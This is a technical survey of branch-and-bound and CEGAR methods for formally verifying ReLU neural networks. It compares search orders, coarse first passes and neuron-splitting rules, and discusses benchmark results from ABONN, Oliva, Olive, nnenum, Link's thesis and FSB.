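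Because the score can mislead, ABONN does not always follow it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising branches and some on neglected ones. In game-playing programs, this method usually estimates the value of a move by playing random games from it. ABONN uses the score from the bound call instead, so its search has no random part.

Each round starts at the root. Where a node already has children, ABONN moves to the child with the larger value of

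score(child) + c·√(2 ln n(parent) / n(child)),

where n counts the nodes in a subtree, including its top node. This rule is called UCB1. The square root is large for a child with a small subtree and shrinks as that subtree grows, so a neglected branch eventually gets its turn. The constant c sets how much this matters, and its default is 0.2.

When ABONN reaches a node without children, it splits the node and makes a bound call on each half. It then sets each ancestor's score to the higher of its two children's scores. A root score of +∞ means the search has found a counterexample, and −∞ means every leaf is proved and the property holds.

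The following example uses a ten-neuron network and invented bounds, with λ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and p = −4 at the root. The root's children are A and B, A's children are A1 and A2, and so on.

| Round | UCB1 value of A | UCB1 value of B | Node split | Children's p | Children's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | root | A −3.6, B −2.8 | 0.50, 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A | A1 −3.2, A2 −2.2 | 0.50, 0.375 |
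| 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | B | B1 −2.6, B2 +0.2 | 0.425, −∞ |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.65 | A1 | A11 −2.4, A12 +0.1 | 0.45, −∞ |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.67 | B1 | B11 violates the property | +∞ |

In round 3, A still has the higher score, 0.50 against 0.40. But A's subtree has three nodes and B's has one, so the bonus is 0.21 for A and 0.36 for B, and ABONN switches to B. It finds the violation at B11 on its tenth bound call. In a tree this small, that saves only two calls over a queue, which would first examine the two children of A2.

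### Greedy and annealed search in Oliva

Oliva keeps the score, which it calls suspiciousness, but changes how the search uses it. The greedy variant, Oliva-GR, always moves to the child with the higher score. Each parent carries the highest score below it, so this path ends at the highest-scoring open node in the tree, which makes Oliva-GR a best-first search. On the invented tree, it would split the root and A as ABONN does, then A1, then A11. It would move to B only once every open node under A scored below 0.40.

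The other variant, Oliva-SA, borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many bad moves early on and fewer as a "temperature" T falls. At each node with two children, it computes

q = exp((lower score − higher score)/T).

With probability q, the algorithm picks a child by a fair coin toss. Otherwise it picks the child with the higher score, so the lower-scoring child has a q/2 chance of being picked. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% each round.

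For children with scores of 0.50 and 0.40, the less suspicious one has a 45% chance of being chosen in the first round, 38% after 100 rounds, 24% after 200 and under 7% after 300. This schedule is slow for the problems in the experiments, where more than half of the baseline's search trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. Each round adds two nodes, so searching such a tree fully takes roughly 25 to 500 rounds. On the smaller trees, Oliva-SA is close to a random walk from the root throughout. The randomness allows a second run with a different seed to explore the tree differently, which ABONN's fixed rule does not.

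### Results for ABONN and Oliva

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They used two fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and three convolutional classifiers of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Their main baseline was a branch-and-bound search with a queue. It used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing which neuron to split as ABONN, so the comparison isolates the effect of search order.

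On the 216 MNIST queries, ABONN solved 149, the queue 154 and α,β-CROWN 139. On the 336 CIFAR-10 queries, ABONN solved 248, the queue 76 and α,β-CROWN 110. The paper's speed-up figures are inconsistent. Its abstract gives up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, while its results section gives around 1 to 5 times and 20 to 80 times, respectively.

The evaluation of Oliva used 690 queries on similar networks, again with a 1,000-second limit, and added NeuralSAT as a baseline. The counts for Oliva-SA come from a single run.

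| Network (ReLU neurons) | Queries | Queue | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva-GR | Oliva-SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers (512) | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers (1,024) | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 base (3,172) | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 deep (6,756) | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 wide (6,244) | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
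| Total | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

The queue is again the fairest baseline for Oliva because it uses the same bounds and split rule. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less fair because both evaluations ran on an eight-core machine with 16 GB of memory, which does not suit α,β-CROWN's large batches.

The "up to 80×" speed-up in the abstract comes from the best single query. Across all queries, Oliva-GR had a median speed-up of 2.21× over the queue and a mean of 7.27×. The median was only 1.04× and 1.10× on the two digit-recognition networks, but 6.93× on the base CIFAR-10 network.

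Both papers also report results separately for false and true properties. For false properties on the base CIFAR-10 network, Oliva-GR's median speed-up was about 2.5 times, and Oliva-SA's speed-up reached 4 times. On the deep network, the median was around 3 times. For true properties, both variants took about as long as the queue. ABONN's breakdown covers the two-layer digit network and the deep CIFAR-10 network. ABONN was faster than the queue on false properties for both. On true properties, it took about as long as the queue on the digit network and was faster on the deep CIFAR-10 network.

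On 25 queries from the wide CIFAR-10 network, Oliva-GR's mean speed-up ranged from 3.39 to 4.69 as λ varied from 0 to 1, with the best at 0.5. The paper concludes that both terms of the score are useful. But at λ = 1 the score ignores the bound, and Oliva-GR always splits the deepest open node, which is plain depth-first search with ties broken at random. If depth-first search alone was at least 3.39 times as fast as the breadth-first queue, most of the gain on these queries came from abandoning breadth-first order, and the score added comparatively little. Neither evaluation includes depth-first search as a baseline in its main results. Both should have, since it is the obvious alternative and needs no score.

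The elaborate selection rules seem to matter less than searching deep in the tree. In a smaller test, ABONN set c to 0, which removes exploration. This did slightly better than c = 0.2 in one of three settings and worse in the other two. Five repeated runs of Oliva-SA mostly took between half and twice as long as Oliva-GR.

The Oliva paper also compares Oliva-SA with ABONN on 34 false properties. On those that took more than 300 seconds, ABONN often found nothing, while repeated runs of Oliva-SA found a counterexample. In one case, ABONN failed even with extra time. A random search can benefit from being repeated, but several runs of up to 1,000 seconds use more computation than one, so the comparison favours Oliva-SA.

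### Verifying a changed network again

Developers often alter a network slightly after verifying it, for example by removing small weights (pruning) or storing weights with fewer bits (quantisation). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present Olive, a tool that reuses the search tree from the original network to decide where to look first in the altered one (*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*).

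Olive builds on Ivan, a 2023 tool that starts its search on an altered network at the leaves of the original network's search tree. Ivan skips the internal nodes because their bound calls failed on the original network and will probably fail again. As with searches from concrete runs, skipping failed calls can save just under half of all bound calls on a true property, if the tree stays the same. Ivan's average speed-up over ordinary branch and bound fits this limit in 12 of 15 altered networks, where it was between 1.59 and 1.98 times.

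Olive adds an ordering of the old leaves. Its greedy variant takes the deepest leaf first and breaks ties by the lower bound on the original network. The new children it creates are deeper still, so it takes them next, which makes this mainly depth-first search too.

The balanced variant guards against a misleading old tree. It treats the old leaves as arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model for balancing trying new options against exploiting known ones. It opens leaves in the greedy order, adding another whenever the number open is at most C·Nᵃ, where N is the number of nodes explored so far and C and a are constants. Otherwise, it uses UCB1 to pick an open leaf and searches below it as ABONN does.

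Zhang and colleagues tested both variants on 1,445 queries with a 1,000-second limit. The 15 altered networks came from pruning and quantising five originals. They report a higher average speed-up for Olive than for Ivan on 14 of the 15. On most networks the difference was modest. For example, on the base CIFAR-10 network with 0.1% of its weights removed, the speed-up was 2.56 times for greedy Olive and 1.74 for Ivan. On the two-layer digit network with 12% of its weights removed, the speed-up was 34.89 times for greedy Olive and 2.31 for Ivan.

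Olive's order made many queries faster, but Olive solved fewer additional queries than Ivan, which has no such order. Across the 15 networks, Ivan solved 105 queries that ordinary branch and bound had not, compared with 85 for balanced Olive and 78 for greedy Olive. Two rows of the results repeat the same figures for Ivan and Olive, possibly a copying error, but dropping either row leaves the ranking unchanged. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the difference between Ivan and Olive.

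As expected, Olive was clearly faster than Ivan on false properties for every original network and about as fast on true ones.

### What a poor order costs when the property holds

All three papers claim that ordering adds almost no overhead when no counterexample exists, and the order-independence argument supports this for the number of bound calls. The Oliva paper adds that choosing the next node takes almost no time compared with solving the linear programs, and its timings for true properties are consistent with this.

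ABONN's search order does not readily explain its gain on true properties for the deep CIFAR-10 network. Fukuda and colleagues call the gain surprising and suggest that the order led the neuron-selection rule to better splits. But order could affect the rule's choices only if the rule depended on more than the current subproblem, and their algorithm defines it as a function of the subproblem alone. Counts of bound calls would settle whether the splits were better, but the breakdown gives only times.

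Ordering also does worse than the queue on some queries, which the averages don't show. The queue solved 8 queries that Oliva-GR missed and 13 that Oliva-SA missed. On the four-layer digit network, Oliva-SA solved 12 fewer queries than the queue, and on one query Oliva-GR took about 50 times as long. A poor order adds little time when the property holds, but it can add a lot when the property is false and the score favors the wrong subproblems. The property in the slow query was therefore probably false, with a violation at a shallow node, where a queue does well.

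The claim also applies only to verifiers that solve subproblems one at a time, not in large batches on a GPU. Oliva-GR could fill a batch with the highest-scoring open nodes, but ABONN and Oliva-SA choose a single node per round, and ABONN's subtree counts change only after that node's bound calls finish. None of the three papers tests a batched version. Best-first search can also need far more memory than depth-first search, because shallow nodes tend to have the worst bounds and the frontier can grow wide.

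### Running an attack first

If the aim is to find violations quickly, an adversarial attack such as projected gradient descent may need much less computation. The three papers respond that a failed attack proves nothing. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a verifier can run an attack first and still branch if the attack fails, without losing its guarantee.

A quick attack on each query seems worth trying. ABONN took 177 seconds on average on the base CIFAR-10 network, so a one-second attack would save as much time as it used there if it settled one query of average length in every 177.

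The Oliva evaluation's choice of queries strengthens the objection. For each image, the evaluation searched for a radius between 0 and 16/255 by repeated halving, starting at 8/255, and accepted a radius as soon as the queue's tree had more than one node. This removes queries that the first bound call settles, but not those that a gradient attack would settle. It can also accept a radius far above the point at which the property becomes false, where violations should be plentiful.

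The only direct test in the evaluations uses a weak attack. NeuralSAT ran a random attack at the start to catch easy violations, yet Oliva-GR solved 226 queries that NeuralSAT did not. The queue could have solved at most 59 of these, so at least 167 were solved within the time limit only because the order changed. By the order-independence argument, nearly all of those must be false properties whose violations the random attack missed.

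By the same reasoning, at least 175 of the properties that Oliva-GR solved and α,β-CROWN did not are probably false. If α,β-CROWN ran its usual gradient attack, this is good evidence that ordered search finds violations that strong attacks miss. But the paper mentions only "default branch-and-bound settings", so it is unclear whether any attack ran. A simple experiment would settle this by running projected gradient descent for a few seconds on each of the 690 queries, discarding those it solves, and comparing the search orders on the rest.

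## Whether a coarse first attempt saves or wastes work

Branch and bound begins with a bound call on the whole query, whatever its search order. On a hard query this call fails, and so do most of the calls on the largest subproblems. CEGAR risks wasting work in the same way but on a larger scale, because it spends its time on coarse analyses that may not settle the query early. EGO starts from a concrete run, where the analysis is exact, and so avoids many of these failures. Which method finishes first depends on how many calls fail, how long a failed call takes and how much of the query each successful call covers.

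### Counting failed calls

The ten-neuron tree from the comparison of upward and downward search generalises to n undecided neurons. Suppose over-approximation succeeds on every path after exactly k splits. A search from the root fails once at each node above depth k, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 failed calls, and succeeds at each of the 2ᵏ nodes at depth k.

An upward search starts with all n neurons fixed and releases them one at a time, in the reverse of the splitting order. To reach a region at depth k, it makes one successful call at each depth from n to k, or n − k + 1 calls. Releasing one more neuron gives a failed call. Sibling regions share a parent, so each pair of the 2ᵏ regions at depth k needs only one failed call. The totals are (n − k + 1)·2ᵏ successful calls and, if k is at least 1, 2ᵏ⁻¹ failed ones.

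If a failed call takes r times as long as a successful one, the two searches cost

from the root: 2ᵏ + r(2ᵏ − 1)
upwards: (n − k + 1)·2ᵏ + r·2ᵏ⁻¹

The upward search is cheaper when r(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1) > (n − k)·2ᵏ. For large k this is roughly r > 2(n − k). With ten neurons the figures are:

| k | Root: failed / successful | Upwards: failed / successful | Upwards is cheaper if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
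| 2 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 36 | 32 |
| 5 | 31 / 32 | 16 / 192 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 255 / 256 | 128 / 768 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 511 / 512 | 256 / 1,024 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1,023 / 1,024 | 512 / 1,024 | 0 |

For all but the smallest k, the upward search makes about half as many failed calls as the downward search. To break even on time, it needs failed calls to take longer than successful ones by some threshold ratio. Near the bottom of the tree, each level the search has to climb raises that ratio by about 2. With 300 undecided neurons and proofs that succeed after 47 splits, a failed call would have to take about 500 times as long as a successful one.

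These thresholds assume that all successful calls take equally long, which favours the search from the root. If the calls on the way up take a tenth as long as the last successful one, every threshold falls to a tenth of its value.

A verifier can also fix the first m neurons without making any bound calls and start at depth m. If m is below k, it makes 2ᵏ − 2ᵐ failed calls instead of 2ᵏ − 1. If m is above k, it makes 2ᵐ calls, all of which succeed. With k = 5, starting at the root takes 63 calls, starting at depth 5 takes 32, and starting at depth 8 takes 256. If all calls take equally long, starting too coarse less than doubles the work, but each level by which the start is too fine doubles it again unless the verifier generalises its results. A verifier with no estimate of k therefore has good reason to start coarse. With a good estimate, it can skip most of the failures and still work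 downwards, which is how Ivan uses the search tree from an earlier version of the network.

### When a single coarse pass pays

Some verifiers make one coarse pass over the whole query and, if it fails, switch to a more precise analysis that reuses nothing from the first. Let C be the time for the coarse pass, E the time for the precise one and p the probability that the coarse pass succeeds. The average time is C + (1 − p)E, which is less than E when p > C/E. A coarse pass that takes 1% as long as the precise analysis therefore saves time on average if it settles more than 1% of queries, but one that takes 80% as long has to settle more than 80%.

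Debona, an entrant in the 2022 verification competition, follows this pattern. According to its developers' summary, reproduced by Müller and colleagues, the tool first computes bounds in which each neuron's upper and lower limits are parallel. It computes independent limits, which takes longer, only if the parallel ones fail. The nnenum entry from the same year combined three types of zonotope with the more precise star sets.

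Both p and C/E vary with the query. A property with a wide margin may need only very rough bounds. For a tight property in a deep network, p can be close to zero because over-approximation errors cascade, as *nnenum* describes.

A simplified model shows how much error can grow through a network. Suppose each of six layers doubles the error it receives and adds one unit. The output error is then 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 units. If the property tolerates an error of 40, the coarse pass fails. Making only the first layer exact removes 32 units and leaves 31, which is within the tolerance. A verifier that started at the output would have to make five layers exact, because the last four contribute only 15 units in total. The doubling is arbitrary, and the weights in a real network can also shrink errors. But the model shows why nnenum's refinement rule makes the earliest over-approximated neuron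 exact first, and why a coarse pass can fail by a wide margin even when each relaxation adds little error.

### Exact path enumeration on ACAS Xu

In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) tested a verifier that makes no coarse attempts at the property. Their method, the exact mode of nnenum, compares a star set with the forbidden outputs only at the end of a complete path. Because the star is exact, no comparison fails through imprecision, so the search makes no failed bound calls of the kind counted above, but it has to check every feasible path separately.

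The experiments tested four properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, 180 queries in total, with a ten-minute limit for each on a laptop. In the first experiment, which compared visiting orders, breadth-first search solved around 90 queries and depth-first search solved around 120, including all those that breadth-first search solved. Most of the gain came from false properties, where depth-first search often reached a violating path quickly. On true properties the two took similar time, as expected from the order-independence argument. The main evaluations of ABONN and Oliva lack a plain depth-first comparison like this one, although this one uses exact analysis and much smaller networks.

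Concrete runs and zonotopes then raised the number solved to about 145 by letting the verifier skip many linear programs. Two further experiments tested the trade-off between precision and time inside the exact analysis. In the first, the verifier bounded every neuron in a layer before splitting on any of them. If a neuron cannot change sign on a star, it cannot change sign on any part of that star, so the result still holds for both halves of a later split. For neurons that can change sign, the early bounds are wasted because the verifier has to recompute them after each split. Overall, bounding the whole layer first gave a slight improvement.

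The second experiment compared two ways to shrink the zonotope after a split. One solved two linear programs per input dimension to find the tightest box around everything that remained. The other used only the newest cut and needed no linear programs. It was less accurate but faster overall. With both changes and twelve parallel threads, the verifier solved all 180 queries.

Bak and colleagues also ran Neurify, which starts from coarse symbolic interval bounds and refines them by splitting. Neurify was usually faster on the queries it finished, but it did not finish them all. Its advantage was clearest on property 1, which requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below 1,500. On one of the networks this score never exceeds 1, so a bound that is wrong by more than a thousand still proves the property. On the other properties, nnenum's exact enumeration was generally faster whenever the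 analysis took more than about two seconds. On the easier queries, part of Neurify's lead came from nnenum's start-up time of 0.6 seconds, during which Neurify could finish 80 queries.

The remaining ACAS Xu properties gave a less favourable picture of exact analysis:

| Property | Answer | nnenum, exact (s) | Neurify (s) | NNV, exact (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | true | 13 | 12 | 671 |
| 6, first part | true | 67 | 3 | 6,230 |
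| 6, second part | true | 76 | 1 | 7,612 |
| 7 | false | 5,948 | 804 | – |
| 8 | false | 0.7 | 64 | – |
| 9 | true | 88 | 393 | 12,576 |
| 10 | true | 12 | 1 | 457 |

A dash means the tool gave no result. Neurify was faster on five of the seven. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. On property 8, it found one in under a second.

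Property 9 shows how much the answer depends on the implementation. nnenum and NNV enumerated the same 338,600 paths, but nnenum took 88 seconds, or 0.26 milliseconds per path, and NNV took 37 milliseconds per path. Neurify took 393 seconds, which is between their total times. Bak and colleagues point out that a comparison using only the original exact implementation would have led to the opposite conclusion about which kind of method suits this property.

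A single coarse pass helped little on the 180 queries. NNV's approximate mode, which keeps one star and relaxes every undecided neuron, proved only 68 of them. Exact enumeration also solved those 68 quickly, and the largest difference between the two was 3.1 seconds against 1.2. E was already small on the queries where the coarse pass succeeded. Neurify's better results probably come more from combining coarse bounds with a moderate number of splits than from the first pass alone.

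These timings are from 2020, before GPU-based bound propagation became standard, and the networks have only five inputs. They show that exact enumeration can compete when the number of feasible paths is in the hundreds of thousands. An image network with thousands of undecided neurons could have far too many paths for any implementation to enumerate.

When a property is false, NNV's exact mode can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate it, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A coarse proof attempt does not provide this set, which may be more useful than one counterexample to a developer who wants to repair the network.

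### Choosing neurons from a failed pass

The formula C + (1 − p)E assumes that a failed coarse pass is entirely wasted. CEGAR is supposed to recover some of that work by using the spurious counterexample to choose which neurons to make exact. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) tested whether the counterexample improves this choice.

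The NeVer2 verifier uses star sets. Its CEGAR version first relaxes every undecided neuron. If the resulting output set contains forbidden outputs, the verifier picks one at random and searches for an input that produces it. It runs the network on sampled inputs, keeps the one whose output is nearest to the chosen output, and samples again around that input. If the search finds a real violation, the property is false.

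Otherwise, the verifier uses the nearest input to rank the neurons. It computes each neuron's relevance with a technique from explainable AI that traces an output back through the layers and assigns each neuron a share of it. It then combines this relevance with the area of the neuron's relaxation triangle, which is −ul/2 for an input range [l, u]. A neuron with range [−2, 2] has an area of 2. One with range [−0.1, 3.9] has an area of 0.195, so treating it exactly would gain little. One variant multiplied relevance by area and chose six neurons anywhere in the network. The other used relevance as a weight in an existing ranking and chose one neuron per layer.

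The baseline, which Demarchi and Guidotti call mixed analysis, works through the network once, without a separate coarse pass. It makes one neuron per layer exact, choosing it by the triangle areas at that point in the analysis. All three methods therefore made six neurons exact and differed only in which six they chose.

The tests covered nine queries, each pairing an ACAS Xu network with a property that holds for it. The mixed analysis proved all nine. Because the counterexample search is random, Demarchi and Guidotti ran each CEGAR variant ten times per query. The first variant succeeded in 58 of 90 runs and the second in 55. On two of the queries, neither variant ever succeeded. The average times were close, at 10.4 seconds for the mixed analysis and 12.3 and 10.3 seconds for the two CEGAR variants.

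Demarchi and Guidotti blame the ranking, which is computed before refinement and not updated as refinement proceeds. In the two-neuron network with the extra neuron ReLU(y − 2.5), a fully coarse pass gives the extra neuron a triangle area of 0.625, so it looks like a candidate for exact treatment, but it turns out to be inactive once the first two neurons are exact. A verifier that ranks all three neurons beforehand can use one of its six choices on a neuron that no longer needs it, while the mixed analysis computes the updated range before choosing.

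This is good evidence that a failed coarse pass can be a poor guide to refinement. It is weaker evidence against CEGAR as a whole, because the algorithm stops after one round of refinement, whatever the result. Further rounds might have proved the remaining queries, but they would have required more passes.

Demarchi and Guidotti also chose the nine queries because over-approximation alone had failed on them. Each of the two properties applies to 42 networks, so if they screened all 84 combinations, over-approximation had already settled the other 75. That number is hard to reconcile with NNV's approximate mode, which produced only 68 proofs on 180 queries across all four properties. Either the two tools' relaxations differ considerably in precision or the screening covered fewer networks. If 75 is right, the coarse first attempt was well worth making on these two properties, and the experiment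 covers only what to do after it fails.

### Link's comparison of exact analysis and CEGAR

No published study appears to run depth-first search, breadth-first search, CEGAR and EGO on the same networks with the same bounds. Link's 2025 thesis comes closest, comparing star-set CEGAR with exact analysis in both search orders and with a single over-approximate pass, all within one software library. It leaves out EGO, so the evidence comparing CEGAR with EGO remains indirect.

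The main benchmark consists of eight small networks that keep a drone hovering at a chosen altitude. Each has 12 inputs and between 48 and 448 hidden ReLU neurons. The input sets are boxes of radius 0.01 or 0.1 around a given input, and the time limit is one hour. The results for radius 0.01 are:

| Network (hidden neurons) | Property | One coarse pass (s) | Exact, depth-first (s) | CEGAR (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
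| AC1 (48) | true | 2.4 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| AC2 (96) | true | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| AC3 (192) | true | 24.3 | 159.4 | 87.4 |
| AC4 (384) | – | 105.0 | timeout | 1,555.6 |
| AC5 (56) | false | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| AC6 (112) | false | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| AC7 (224) | true | 43.2 | 139.5 | 314.3 |
| AC8 (448) | false | 77.2 | 94.2 | 286.7 |

CEGAR was faster on three of the eight networks, and on AC4 it was the only complete method to finish. Across the other seven networks, CEGAR took a total of 719 seconds and exact analysis took 416.

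The coarse pass settled none of the eight queries. It could not have settled the three false properties, because an over-approximation alone never establishes a violation. The pass took less than a fifth as long as the whole exact analysis on AC1 and AC3, but it took 82% as long on AC8 and longer than the exact analysis on AC5.

The coarse passes take so long partly because relaxation makes the later problems larger. Splitting a neuron adds only one constraint to a star, while relaxing it adds one variable and three constraints. On AC1 at radius 0.1, CEGAR's problems had up to 36 variables and 96 constraints, the result of adding 24 relaxations to 12 inputs and their 24 limits. In the exact analysis of the same query, every star had 12 variables and at most 41 constraints. On AC7 at radius 0.01, CEGAR made about half as many checks as exact analysis (45 against 88) but took more than twice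 as long.

At radius 0.1, CEGAR ran out of time on every network. Exact analysis finished only on AC1, where it took 38 minutes and produced 2,660 final stars. A single coarse pass on the same query took eight minutes and gave no answer.

Link chose the CEGAR settings after testing several alternatives for each step. The simplest way to find where a spurious counterexample entered the analysis is to trace it back one operation at a time, which took 2,927 seconds in total on AC7. Binary search over the operations cut the total to 658 seconds, and reusing earlier results cut it to 556. Link finally preferred a method that narrows the search using unsatisfiable cores, which are small sets of constraints that contradict one another. It took 603 seconds on AC7 but was faster on half of the networks.

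Link's fastest version of CEGAR stops over-approximating a neuron as soon as that neuron introduces a spurious counterexample, and treats it exactly in all later rounds. With tracing by unsatisfiable cores, this rule cut the time from 603 to 314 seconds on AC7, from 534 to 287 on AC8, and from 2,643 to 1,556 on AC4. A more cautious rule, which made the neuron exact only where the same spurious point recurred, brought no improvement and often took longer. Saving old counterexamples to test against later abstractions did not help overall either, and raised the time on AC7 to 377 seconds.

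Link's two exact searches also test the order-independence argument directly. On every true property that both finished, breadth-first and depth-first search produced the same number of final stars and took nearly the same time. On AC8, where the property is false, depth-first search took 94 seconds and breadth-first search took 361 seconds.

The second benchmark is a classifier that tells rocks from metal cylinders by their sonar echoes, with boxes of radius 0.0001 around 208 recorded signals. On all but ten signals, the coarse and exact analyses carried out the same computation, because the box was too small to leave any neuron undecided. The coarse pass proved the property on eight of those ten, but in total it took 89.4 seconds and exact analysis took 89.5, so even with p at 80% it saved almost no time. On the other two signals the property was false. For one of them, CEGAR took 1,039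 seconds to establish this, while exact analysis took 6.8. Both needed only a few steps, but the output in the slow case still contained one over-approximated activation.

CEGAR was faster on three of four queries in the third benchmark, a thermostat controller with two layers of ten neurons. All the times were under half a second, so this is weak evidence.

Some of CEGAR's disadvantage in these tests comes from repeated work. Each round discards and rebuilds parts of the previous analysis, including parts already proved safe. Link describes a remedy that the thesis does not implement. If a star is safe, then any later star that results from the same operations, with some relaxations replaced by exact treatment, lies inside it and is also safe. A verifier that recorded the operations could skip such stars without a slow containment test. This would bring CEGAR closer to branch and bound,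 which never revisits a subproblem it has proved. Link also notes that exact analysis is easy to run in parallel, while CEGAR's rebuilding makes parallel processing harder. None of the tests used parallel processing, so the gap could be wider on a machine with many cores.

Results for merged networks favour a coarse start more, since NARv, the merging tool from Liu and colleagues, did better than plain Marabou on hard queries. But the baseline was Marabou as of 2022, not fast exact enumeration. A merged network is also smaller than the original, whereas relaxing neurons in a star makes the linear programs larger, so a failed pass can take much less computation in CEGAR that merges neurons than in CEGAR that relaxes them.

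### Verifying two networks at once

Exact splitting does especially badly when the verifier compares two nearly identical networks, such as an original and a compressed copy. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) extends exact path enumeration to this problem, checking whether the two outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a given set. Even with zonotopes used to avoid linear programs, the exact version took 54,390 seconds, about 15 hours, on nine test queries.

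Many of its splits achieve little. Suppose a neuron in the original network has the sum x1 + x2 and its counterpart in the copy has x1 + 1.01·x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. After a split on the first neuron, the second sum can still be positive or negative, so exact analysis splits again and creates a thin sliver between two almost identical lines. But on the half where x1 + x2 is at least 0, the second sum ranges only from −0.01 to 2.01, so the triangle relaxation would introduce an error of at most 0.01. The slivers also cause numerical problems for linear-programming solvers, so Teuber and colleagues confirm that a branch is infeasible in exact rational arithmetic before they discard it.

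At the end of a path, a coarse check can be both fast and precise if it uses the variables that the two outputs share. Suppose the outputs are 3α + 1 and 2.9α + 1, with α between −1 and 1. Comparing their ranges separately bounds the difference at 5.9, but subtracting the expressions first gives 0.1α, which bounds it at 0.1. Teuber and colleagues do this subtraction on zonotopes, where finding the maximum takes only a sum, and solve linear programs on star sets only if the zonotope is too loose.

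To reduce the number of splits, the verifier over-approximates some neurons instead of splitting on them. The paper examines refinement heuristics separately. The verifier outperformed an earlier mixed-integer programming method on four of five benchmarks for this property. That comparison shows that path enumeration with selective over-approximation can be competitive, but it does not isolate the effect of the refinement strategy.

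## Whether the choice of split matters more than the order of visits

For a true property, changing the visiting order cannot reduce the number of bound calls, because the verifier examines the same tree in any order. A different splitting rule produces a different tree, which may be much smaller.

One more input and one more neuron are enough to show this on the two-neuron network. Let x3 also range over [−1, 1], and let the output be

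y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.1·ReLU(x3).

The property "y is below 2.5" is still true, since the new neuron adds at most 0.1. If the verifier splits on neurons 1 and 2 as before, the proof still takes five bound calls, with neuron 3 relaxed throughout. If it splits on neuron 3 first, the upper bounds on the two halves are 3 and 3.1, hardly better than the 3.1 at the root. Each half then needs its own five-node tree, for a total of 11 calls. With k minor neurons like this one, whose weights add up to less than 0.5, splitting on all of them first gives 6·2ᵏ − 1 nodes, or 6,143 for ten neurons, whatever order the verifier visits them in.

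For a false property, both choices matter. The splits determine how deep in the tree a violation first becomes detectable, and the order determines how soon the search reaches that point. ABONN and Oliva change only the order. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* takes the rule for choosing a neuron as given. The papers on splitting rules do not vary the order, so nobody has measured both effects on the same false properties.

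### Input splits and neuron splits

Bunel and colleagues give two reasons for cutting input ranges. An input cut only changes the limits of a box, so it never creates a contradictory subproblem. It also narrows the ranges of neurons in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron may not narrow the ranges in earlier layers.

The second advantage fades as the number of inputs grows. If a neuron adds up n inputs with equal weights and ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by 1/(2n). That is 10% for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but only 0.06% for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Testing every input before each split also takes longer when there are more inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only neuron splits, and verifiers for image classifiers generally do the same.

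A verifier can also choose between splitting an input and splitting a neuron. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) scores inputs and neurons on a single scale and splits whichever scores highest. It allows input splits only down to a set depth, because a verifier that could keep splitting inputs forever might never finish.

### BaBSR and FSB

The most thorough way to choose a neuron to split is to try every split, run a bound call on both halves and keep the split with the best result. Optimisation researchers call this full strong branching. With 6,000 undecided neurons, choosing a single split would take 12,000 bound calls, so verifiers use approximations.

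BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced, estimates the improvement from each split without trying any. For a neuron with input range [l, u] and bias b, let ν be the weight of its output in the bound on the margin with the sign reversed, so that ν is positive if the neuron lowers the margin. Let s = u/(u − l). The score is

| min(s·ν·b, (s − 1)·ν·b) − (u·l/(u − l))·max(ν, 0) |.

For a neuron without a bias that lowers the margin, this score is ν times the maximum error of the neuron's triangle relaxation, −ul/(u − l). If the neuron does not lower the margin, the score is 0. In the three-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 both score 1 and neuron 3 scores 0.05, so BaBSR avoids the bad first split on neuron 3. One backward pass through the network computes the scores of all neurons.

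*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced FSB (filtered smart branching), which uses similar scores only to shortlist at most two candidates from each layer. FSB then computes quick bounds for both halves of each candidate split and picks the candidate whose worse half has the best bound. For a network with four hidden layers, it computes at most 16 quick bounds per split.

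The same paper compared the two rules with the bounding method held fixed. It used 100 robustness queries on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit:

| Network | BaBSR's rule: mean subproblems | Mean time (s) | FSB: mean subproblems | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 146,700 | 823 | 85,434 | 546 |
| Wide | 67,496 | 524 | 20,324 | 247 |
| Deep | 15,443 | 234 | 1,702 | 32 |

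FSB also beat a graph neural network trained to choose splits, which needed 3,959 subproblems and 88 seconds on the deep network.

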